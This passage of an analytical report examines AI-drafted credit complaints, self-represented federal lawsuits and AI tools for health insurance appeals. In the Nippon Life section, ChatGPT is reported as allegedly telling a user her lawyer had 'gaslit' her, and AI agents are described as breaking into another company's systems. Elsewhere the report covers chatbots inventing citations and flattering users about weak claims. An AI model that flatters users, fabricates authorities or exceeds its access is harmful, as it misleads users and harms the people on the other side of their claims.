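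The CFPB kept up with forwarding the complaints, sending 97% of them to the company within a day. The credit bureaus lacked the capacity to handle them, even before complaint volumes were at their highest. In 2021, according to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items. That is about 220,000 items per worker, or nearly 900 every working day. TransUnion says it has added staff since then, but wouldn't say how many. By mid-2025, all three credit bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint forwarded by the CFPB. The CFPB also found near-identical replies that the bureaus had used more than 1,000 times. A clearer complaint may not help much if the company sends the same reply to everyone.

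### New hurdles for complainants

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added three notices to its complaint website that people must click through before they can complain about a credit bureau. The notices tell them to dispute the error with the company first, and warn that the company may otherwise ignore the complaint. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*, the notices also tell people that by complaining too early they are keeping the system from serving others.

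ProPublica found that the notices appeared a week after the credit bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, wrote to the CFPB. The association says the changes are necessary because misuse of the website diverts resources from legitimate concerns. It also wanted identity checks and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

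If people are asked to go to the company first, it is hard to establish who has done so. Around 90% of people who complain about inaccurate reports and failed investigations say they had already tried. In the CFPB's figures for 2024 and early 2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of these complaints and TransUnion in about 30%. In nearly every month, Experian confirmed earlier disputes at least as often as complainants claimed them. The difference is probably in how the companies keep or search their records, since it seems unlikely that people who complain about Experian are so much more diligent. If a company can turn away anyone whose earlier dispute it can't find, it has less reason to keep good records.

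The CFPB announced a broader overhaul on 24 June 2026. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and new text on the form emphasises that third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency also planned to check postal addresses and was considering new ways for credit bureaus to return complaints from people who hadn't used the direct route or who seemed to be abusing the system. A new manual sets out how companies should label their replies.

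Experts in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warned that the February changes added "friction" to deter legitimate complaints. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, also opposed the changes, and senators cited its comments in a July letter (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026).

This objection is stronger against some of the measures than others. Verifying a phone number takes an honest complainant about a minute, but could be a real obstacle for someone filing thousands of complaints under invented names. The warnings probably deter individuals more than firms, because a firm that files complaints for a living will click through them, while a nervous first-time filer may give up.

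In August the CFPB said it would also stop publishing complaint narratives because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Consumer advocates warned that this would make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). The complaints had helped inform several ProPublica stories (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*). Shin and colleagues also relied on the narratives, so outside researchers can't extend their study to new complaints.

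### Three credit bureaus under the same flood

In March 2026 ProPublica compared how often the three credit bureaus had granted relief. Experian granted it for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024, but for less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for several years, then began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. At Equifax, relief mostly kept up with the growing number of complaints.

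Equifax was also the bureau under a new agreement with the regulator. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, it settled a CFPB case about how it investigated disputes. It agreed to pay $15 million and follow a binding order for five years. Among other things, the order required it to avoid relying on faulty information from creditors and to stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes.

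The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it. In February 2025 a new acting director ordered the agency to stop nearly all of its work, and that month it dropped a separate lawsuit against TransUnion. The agency had sued Experian over its handling of disputes shortly before the change of administration, and that case was still active when ProPublica published its comparison.

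The CFPB's totals seem more encouraging than ProPublica's rates. The three credit bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the CFPB added up cases across the three companies while ProPublica calculated a rate for each one.

The total number of complaints that end in relief can rise even if one company almost stops granting it, as long as complaints multiply and the other companies still grant relief in enough cases. The CFPB received about 5.1 million complaints about the three companies in 2025. If each company received a third of them, or 1.7 million, Experian would have granted relief in only 17,000 cases at a rate of 1%. Equifax and TransUnion would then account for nearly all of the 2.1 million cases of relief, and would have granted it in about 61% of the complaints against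 them.

The way companies label their responses may also explain part of the contrast. The CFPB learned that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. It also found that companies' most common labeling error is to write "closed with explanation" when the person did get relief. Some of Experian's fall could therefore reflect a change in labeling. Experian didn't answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline, but said it investigates all legitimate complaints. TransUnion said it had changed how it handles complaints from third parties and now sends those with too little documentation to an internal channel.

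A flood of bogus complaints would lower the relief rate even at a company that treated honest complainants well. But it should have lowered Equifax's rate too, since people often complain about all three companies at once. In one case ProPublica found, a Texan complained about a fraudulent account on their credit report, and Equifax granted relief but Experian and TransUnion did not.

The Equifax comparison is limited because it involves one company, which may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the order. The order also didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. A high relief rate doesn't prove accuracy either, because a credit bureau could clear its queue by deleting true entries. However, the earlier history also suggests that enforcement matters. The CFPB criticised the three companies' investigations in 2022, and relief rates rose over the next few years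 to about ten times their 2020 level. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that the companies make an effort only because of lawsuits or a regulator.

If that is right, a drafting tool can improve a complaint without giving the company much reason to act on it. The overall relief rate for complaints against Experian in 2025 was below 1%, so if AI wrote half of them, fewer than 2% of the AI-written ones could have succeeded. By contrast, the tenant's better-drafted claim was worth $560 to her because a court could have made the landlord pay.

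Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose case ProPublica followed, needed little help with paperwork. Her credit report included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and the loan's account manager had confirmed that she didn't owe it. She disputed the loan twice with the credit bureaus and then, in June 2025, complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail and enclosed the account manager's letter. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. In January 2026 she sued all three bureaus. Private lawsuits become more important when a regulator does less, and a growing number of people now bring them without a lawyer.

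## People suing in US federal courts without a lawyer

A credit bureau can answer a complaint with a form letter, but if it ignores a lawsuit, a judge can order it to pay. Lawsuits are also much harder to bring. US courts call a person who brings or defends a case without a lawyer a self-represented, or "pro se", litigant. For about twenty years, these litigants appeared in roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share began to rise sharply about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

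### What a plaintiff has to do

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) calls federal courts the hardest test for people without lawyers. A plaintiff must first show that the case belongs there, either because it depends on federal law or because the parties are from different states and the dispute is over more than $75,000. The tenant with the broken heating would have to take her $900 claim to a state court. The federal filing fee is $405, about double the median in state courts, although people who can't afford it can apply for a waiver.

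The plaintiff writes a complaint, which must name a legal theory and state enough facts to make it plausible. Most state courts require only a description of the dispute. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the plaintiff must respond. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence and file more motions before any trial. Judges have to read filings from people without lawyers charitably, but they still do worse than people with lawyers in similar cases.

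With an LLM, most of the writing takes little effort. The LLM can suggest which law applies, draft the complaint, explain a rule and produce a reply to the other side's motion in minutes. The plaintiff still has to pay the same filing fee, find the evidence and get the important facts into the complaint.

### Twice as many self-represented plaintiffs

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026. They matched these to 46 million docket entries, the court's records of every filing, order and hearing. They also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026.

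| Year | Self-represented share of cases | Self-represented cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

Case figures are for fiscal years, which end in September. From 2005 to 2022, self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, whose cases nearly doubled to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant, so most of the new plaintiffs probably wouldn't have sued otherwise, though some people may have dropped their lawyers and been replaced by other clients.

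The growth was concentrated in formulaic cases. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT. The self-represented share rose steeply in the half where this had been common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and consumer credit, but barely moved in the other half, which includes patents and securities.

They explain the pattern with a small model. Let *V* be what a lawyer is worth to a plaintiff, counting both the better expected result and the work saved, and let *p* be the lawyer's price. People represent themselves when *V* is below *p*. If AI lowers *V* by an amount *a*, then

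rise in self-represented share ≈ *a* × *f*(*p*),

where *f*(*p*) measures how many people were close to indifferent about hiring a lawyer. Few people with a patent case were anywhere near that point, so a chatbot changes little for them.

By mid-2025, self-represented cases also generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, which looks like the start of the arms race that Schneier and Sanders expected. Judges and clerks were doing more work, but the courts closed about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic, so the queues that Hammond predicted hadn't yet appeared in these figures.

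Shah and Levy stress that the study is descriptive. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and they claim only that the rise is hard to explain without AI. The 18% figure is also rough, because it comes from 36 complaints out of 200 (95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%). The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote, so some later accounts are wrong to describe the figure as a share of self-represented people's filings.

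The 2024 figures raise a small problem for the AI explanation. The self-represented share of cases grew by 3.1 percentage points that year, but the detector found AI text in only 3.5% of complaints. AI could explain the whole rise only if nearly all of those complaints would not have been filed without it, or if the sample missed many other AI-written complaints. The sample probably did miss many, because it came from a public archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers fill, and which has too few self-represented cases.

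### How the cases ended

Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed under 1%.

The fall in losses may partly reflect a change in who was in court. Self-represented people who were only defendants accounted for about 19% of these cases before ChatGPT and 9% in 2025. If these defendants often lost, their shrinking share would lower the overall loss rate even if nobody's chances had improved.

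These totals mix people who used AI with people who didn't. In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami tried to separate them, using 12,842 self-represented complaints about civil rights and various federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how many words typical of LLMs it contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Cohen-Sasson set a cutoff using complaints from before ChatGPT and labeled any complaint that scored above it "AI-flagged". Among complaints written without a court's standard form, the AI-flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

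The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others. That difference means little because the flagged group had only 47 judgments, about three of them wins. These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because the rates here exclude cases that ended without a judgment.

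Part of the dismissal gap may come from timing. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints tend to be recent. The recent cases that have already ended mostly ended quickly, and dismissals often come early. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases could distort the results. Shah and Levy avoided the problem by following every case for the same 180 days, and found only a small rise in dismissals.

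If the gap is real, *The New Pro Se* offers several possible reasons for it. An LLM can easily supply citations, but a federal complaint mainly needs specific facts. Easier drafting may also attract weaker cases. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may convince someone that a poor claim is good. The first problem came up in Arizona, where a federal judge ordered a man to rewrite his complaint without AI. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2025), the apparently AI-written original listed statutes and other legal authority but contained no factual allegations.

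Unlike AI-written lawsuits, AI-written credit complaints won relief more often than those written without AI. An employee handling complaints has some freedom to be generous to a person who writes well, but a judge has to dismiss a claim that fails the legal test, however well written it is.

In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names hadn't appeared before, compared with 70.2% of unflagged complaints. It is therefore unlikely that a few serial litigants caused the trend.

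Some of these litigants win. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write motions in an international custody dispute and won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). But his opponent, his ex-wife, didn't have a lawyer either.

### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI is driving the increase and objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden.

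Its first argument is that the rise began in 2021, well before ChatGPT, while households were falling behind on their debts. People in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. Shah and Levy's figures partly counter this, because the early rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In one of their two databases, which gives somewhat higher shares, the self-represented share was 14.1% in fiscal 2019, 12.5% in 2021, and 14.1% again in 2022. By 2025 it was 19.9%.

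Debt suits should also have produced more self-represented defendants, but there were fewer. Hardship could still lead people to bring their own cases, for example to stop a foreclosure. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, when it should have risen if poverty was the main cause. This drop doesn't rule out financial pressure on people who earn too much for a waiver but too little to afford a lawyer.

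Georgetown Law also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012 without help from chatbots, and that formulaic cases tend to involve poorer people than patent or securities cases do. The concentration in formulaic cases therefore fits both explanations. Court records don't include people's incomes, so they can't be used to separate the two.

The second argument is that more people may have had to sue for themselves because regulators were doing less. By October 2025 the CFPB had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. This can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration. It could explain some of the growth in 2025, when self-represented cases increased by about 10,000, compared with 4,100 the year before. Researchers could test this by checking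 whether suits grew fastest in the areas of law where enforcement fell most.

The third argument is that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on legal text and on writing by people whose first language isn't English. Pangram's maker keeps its method private, and Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark behind it didn't include legal documents. But when Shah and Levy tested it on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, it flagged only one. A steady error rate also couldn't produce a rise from 1% to 18%. The test is weaker evidence about self-represented immigrants, since the sample contained too few people without lawyers. Detectors also miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, which would make the true share higher.

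Georgetown Law correctly says that self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often, but it leaves out the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and losses together still fell, from about 79% of cases to 76%.

### Companies that sue in bulk

Georgetown Law's last objection is that companies file in bulk too, particularly to collect debts. A few companies bring most of these suits, and they aim to win by default. If the person they sue doesn't respond, the court can order payment without a hearing on whether the debt is real or the amount is right. Georgetown Law's response cites evidence from state courts that corporate filers already use AI.

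Low-cost drafting helps this business as much as it helped the landlord with 500 deposits. A chatbot could help a person write an answer to a lawsuit, but only if she knows about the suit and acts before the deadline.

The federal data can't show how large this problem is, because state and local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation. Georgetown Law says federal filings by people and companies with lawyers rose nearly 8% from 2020 to 2025. Cohen-Sasson compared the averages before and after ChatGPT's release and found a 3.2% fall.

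### Donald Sauve's second lawsuit

After his marriage ended, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. His handwritten complaint asked for $275,000, and the court dismissed it within a month because it lacked jurisdiction. Three months later he filed a new complaint that he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Decoder, which drew on a New York Times report.

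The new complaint was neatly typed and came with 50 more filings, including a "case law synthesis". According to TechSpot, court staff had to read, label and record every document before the court dismissed that case too. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz then ordered that any further filings be "shredded without any additional notice".

Sauve's first case had failed on jurisdiction, a problem that better writing can't fix. The court already published a *Pro Se Civil Guidebook* to explain its procedures, and in October 2025 it added a *GenAI FAQ* for people using AI. Neither stops a determined person from filing. AI let Sauve produce far more documents, and the people who received them included his ex-wife and court officials.

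### Warnings, fines and bans

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered invented citations, because anyone who signs a filing vouches for it after a reasonable inquiry. In *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, Robertson (2026), a magistrate judge in Oklahoma, reminded everyone appearing before him that the rule applies to people without lawyers. The federal court for the Middle District of Georgia warns in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a self-represented plaintiff could lose the whole case because of mistakes.

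Such mistakes are common. A database of AI errors in court filings contained 1,353 cases, 804 of which involved self-represented people, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*.

Judges usually start with a warning. In August 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant, about error-filled citations. She fined him $2,900 when the problem continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). An Oklahoma wrestling coach is contesting a $500 fine from another judge. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts his case among more than a dozen self-represented suits against employers that led to warnings or sanctions. New York's state judges have avoided large fines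 for non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Some judges also have rules on AI use that apply before any error occurs, and these vary from judge to judge. A standing order from Judge Broderick requires a certification about AI use and allows the court to strike filings without one, according to a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Ropes & Gray also reports that a judge at the Federal Trade Commission's in-house tribunal required people to certify either that they hadn't drafted with AI or that "human attorneys or paralegals" had checked the result. Read literally, the second option excludes anyone who can't afford an attorney or a paralegal.

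The strictest approach is a ban. A *Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* in the Northern District of Ohio forbids both lawyers and self-represented people from using AI to prepare any filing. It exempts information from search engines such as Google, which now answer many questions with AI-written text, so an honest litigant may not know what the order allows. A ban also treats Sauve's 50 filings the same as one careful complaint. Rules against false citations target the harm more directly, and a careful plaintiff can comply with them.

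### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for a litigant's use of ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening it. He said the release she had signed made this impossible. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she allegedly gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to pursue the insurer through two cases with more than 60 filings.

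In a complaint filed in March, Nippon (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It also accuses Dela Torre of citing an invented case, "Carr v. Gateway". Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* identifies a real case of that name, but it is from a different court and year than those cited, and is about consumers instead of employee benefits.

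OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, OpenAI argued that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tool, and quotes OpenAI's description of some AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they broke into another company's systems.

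Illinois has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious one to use. Nippon relied instead on an older act aimed at unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026.

If Nippon wins, AI companies may stop their chatbots from drafting court documents or commenting on a user's case. This would have very little effect on an insurer with its own lawyers, but plaintiffs without lawyers would lose much of their new help. Some could switch to an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. Those less confident with technology would probably go back to working without that help. A narrower rule could allow drafting but make companies liable when their chatbots invent cases or encourage claims that the user's own documents rule out.

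### Whether more lawsuits mean more power

More suits have brought more settlements. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while quarterly dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The records don't include settlement terms, and some settlements may have given the plaintiff little or nothing.

A settlement can also depend more on legal costs than on the strength of the claim. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites the law firm Fisher Phillips's finding that self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025. A weak claim might have an expected award of $1,000 and cost the plaintiff $500 to pursue and the employer $20,000 to defend. By the formula used for the tenant, an even split gives the plaintiff $10,750, nearly all of it because the employer wants to avoid legal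 fees. That would be a real relative gain, but it would have little to do with whether the employer did anything wrong. Galanter's repeat player would often refuse to pay, to avoid inviting more suits.

The most promising example of people using AI against a powerful institution comes from Vermont. Self-represented cases in the federal court there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants asking the court to make US Citizenship and Immigration Services decide applications it had delayed. Online communities shared instructions for drafting the suit with AI. One guide recommended using free software, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check the draft, and filing in Vermont because the court was fast.

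These plaintiffs had specific grievances and wanted decisions on their applications, which an agency could easily give. If the agency decided an application after the applicant sued, the case could end in dismissal even though the applicant had got what they asked for. Shah and Levy don't say how many plaintiffs got decisions this way. If the agency moved people who sued to the front of the queue without working faster overall, other immigrants had to wait longer.

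## Appeals against health insurers' refusals

A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay is in much the same position as someone suing without a lawyer. She needs to cite the right rules to an opponent that handles such disputes every day. But US insurers and hospitals are also adopting AI, so this case gives some idea of what happens to a relative gain from AI once everyone has it.

### How refusals and appeals work

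An insurer can refuse coverage before or after treatment. For some treatments, the doctor has to ask for approval beforehand, which is called prior authorisation. Otherwise, the doctor or hospital sends a claim after the treatment, and the insurer decides whether to pay it. The insurer may refuse because it considers the treatment medically unnecessary, because the plan excludes the service, or because a form is incomplete.

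A patient who objects to a refusal starts with an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If it still refuses, she may be able to appeal externally to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. However, the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* explains that federal rules restrict external appeals to disputes over medical necessity, which account for only about 5% of refusals.

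Few refusals reach external appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace. In 2024 their insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed against at least 263,000 of these refusals, about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. At least 5,881 cases went to external appeal.

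In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, by contrast, about half of people who had experienced a refusal said they challenged it. Both figures can be right, because KFF counts every refused claim, including duplicates that a patient may never notice, while the survey covered care a doctor had recommended. Many people who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, and others doubted they had the right or didn't know whom to contact.

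### From refusal letter to appeal

Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit, offers these patients a free tool. According to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), the user uploads the refusal letter, the insurance policy and any supporting documents, such as a doctor's letter. The software first analyses the refusal, then searches the policy and outside medical evidence for grounds to contest it, according to POZ's *AI vs. AI*.

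The tool then drafts a letter that cites its sources, and it can draw on past rulings. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a California regulator has overturned such a requirement before, an AI model can reuse the regulator's wording.

The user checks the draft and sends it to the insurer. Counterforce's letters also go to the state insurance regulator, according to CareYaya's *AI is helping patients fight insurance company denials* (2025). Counterforce has demonstrated "Maxwell", a voice assistant that phones insurers. In CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*, co-founder Neal Shah says the system never makes anything up. This is hard to believe of any LLM, and a patient may not recognise an invented medical study, so the claim needs independent testing.

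Joani Reisen had taken the same ADHD medicine for more than ten years when her insurer stopped covering it and called it "experimental". Her doctors supported her, but the insurer rejected two appeals. She won after turning to Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The earlier experiments with credit complaints make it plausible that a better letter helped, although a third appeal might have succeeded without one.

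### What a 70% success rate would mean

*ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, published on the website of CareYaya, another company Shah founded, reports that Counterforce's letters reverse 70% of refusals. ShiftShapers' *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah* gives a similar figure and compares it with a national rate of 40 to 50%. If the ordinary rate is 44% and Counterforce's true rate is 70 to 75%, the tool would add 26 to 31 percentage points, about four times the effect that Shin and colleagues estimated for AI-written financial complaints.

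The ordinary success rate of appeals depends heavily on the kind of refusal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports Bloomberg's analysis of five large insurers. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* summarises a study of 51,394 external appeals in New York. None of their figures measures the effect of AI.

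| Kind of refusal | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Prior authorisation at five large insurers, 2025 | – | About half |
| New York external appeals, 2019–2025 | – | 46.7% |

Counterforce could therefore reach a 70% success rate through its mix of cases alone. If 77% of its users had refusals like those in Medicare Advantage and the rest had refusals like those in marketplace plans, 70% of all its users would win with ordinary letters.

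Missing results could have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 people use the tool and 440 win, the ordinary rate. If 90% of the winners tell the company but only 30% of the losers do, the company would count 396 wins and 168 losses, a success rate of 70%.

The company's own statements also leave the size of the effect unclear. In May 2025 GrepBeat reported the company's success rate as just over 50%, compared with 40% for other appeals. In February 2026 Shah told the HealthWell Foundation (2026) that up to 75% of appealed refusals succeed in general. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same upper figure a year earlier, according to HealthLeaders' *Payers deny 850M claims a year. The few who appeal often win* (2025). If 75% were typical, a tool with a 70% success rate would not have improved an appeal's chances.

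A randomised trial could settle this. To test the letters alone, researchers could recruit people who had already decided to appeal, then give half of them the AI tool and the other half a plain template. With about 390 appeals in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 44% to 54%. That should be feasible for a service that says it has handled thousands of refusals.

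The tool may do more good by persuading more people to appeal than by making their appeals more successful. In the marketplace plans, raising the success rate from 34% to 70% would produce about 95,000 more reversals a year. Raising the share of refusals appealed to 1%, at the current success rate, would produce about 200,000 more, though the extra cases might be weaker than the ones people appeal now.

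To measure this effect, a trial would have to assign people to groups before they decide whether to appeal, and follow even those who never do. It should use insurers' records to measure treatment received and money paid, and should also track how long patients waited. Another group should get only a reminder of their rights, since that might achieve much of the same benefit without AI.

### How insurers use AI

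A 2024 survey of large health insurers by state regulators found that 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims (cited in Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, 2026). Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it. These figures don't show how often AI leads to a refusal. AI can also help patients by approving straightforward requests quickly.

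Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms refused claims without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of refused claims succeeded on appeal. That figure, if accurate, covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and those patients probably had better cases than the ones who did not appeal. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm.

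Some states now require a human to make the final decision. Illinois, for example, allows only a clinical peer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. But KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that state insurance laws generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. Human review can also be superficial. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary will suggest the "right" answer to the reviewer, and they want a medical professional to assess complex requests without such a summary.

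They also describe how a tool meant to help with appeals could reward an insurer for being stubborn. Suppose an insurer rejects every appeal for a certain drug. Software trained on those results will predict that further appeals will fail, and a hospital that relies on it will stop filing them. The insurer then has even less reason to change its policy.

The federal government is also using AI this way. In six states, its WISeR pilot pays technology companies to help decide prior authorisation requests in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required them. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair expects private insurers and state programmes to copy the approach if it becomes normal in Medicare.

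### Who pays for the arms race

When doctors began drafting appeals with chatbots, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, predicted that "their AI will deny our AI", according to *Why prior authorization could become an AI 'arms race'* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospital, insurance, technology and government leaders at a January 2026 workshop said they were already seeing this. *Administrative AI* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026), which reports on the workshop, describes "bot wars" in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request.

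Each round of a prior authorisation request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30. AI can cut the cost of each round and still raise the total if it leads to more rounds. For example, if the combined cost falls from $70 to $30 but the two sides go through three rounds instead of one, they spend $90. The institute found no evidence that AI had so far lowered the overall cost. Its report relies largely on what participants said, so it can't show how common the bot wars are.

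More money is at stake in billing. AI "scribes" turn recordings of patients' visits into notes that can justify more expensive billing codes. After one hospital system introduced a scribe, visits by established patients billed at the two highest levels rose by 7% and 5%, and revenue rose by about $1,000 a month per clinician. Some of these higher bills may be more accurate than before. Insurers have responded by automatically lowering some codes and cutting some payments.

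These cuts can also hurt doctors and hospitals that never adopted AI, which are more often small, rural or independent. Patients also pay, through their share of the larger bill and later through higher premiums. That helps explain how hospitals and insurers can both profit from the escalation while total costs rise, as *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues. A hospital is an unreliable ally for a patient because the same software may help get her scan approved and then increase what she owes for the appointment.

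### Could appeals make wrongful refusals unprofitable?

Supporters of the appeal tools hope that insurers will stop refusing valid claims once most patients fight back. Sceptics expect insurers to automate their replies and carry on. Which is more likely depends partly on what an insurer gains from refusing a valid claim. On average, this is

*V*(1 − *ar*) − *c* − *ak*,

where *V* is the value of the claim, *a* the share of patients who appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, *c* the cost of issuing a refusal and *k* the cost of handling an appeal.

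Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim is worth $100, a refusal costs the insurer $5 to issue, an appeal costs it $50 to handle, and patients win 80% of their appeals. If only 1% of patients appeal, the insurer gains an average of about $94 per refusal. If free AI tools raise the share who appeal to 80%, it loses an average of $9 per refusal and has a good reason to pay valid claims the first time.

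But if the insurer's own AI then cuts its costs to $1 per refusal and $5 per appeal, refusing becomes profitable again, earning it $31. That is well below $94, so patients as a group keep much of their gain, but the insurer still has a reason to refuse. For a $1,000 claim, refusing would have remained profitable even without the insurer's AI.

This is because an insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it already owed. In this example, a penalty of a little over half the claim's value for each lost appeal would make refusing unprofitable at either size. The credit bureaus had a similar incentive once enforcement weakened.

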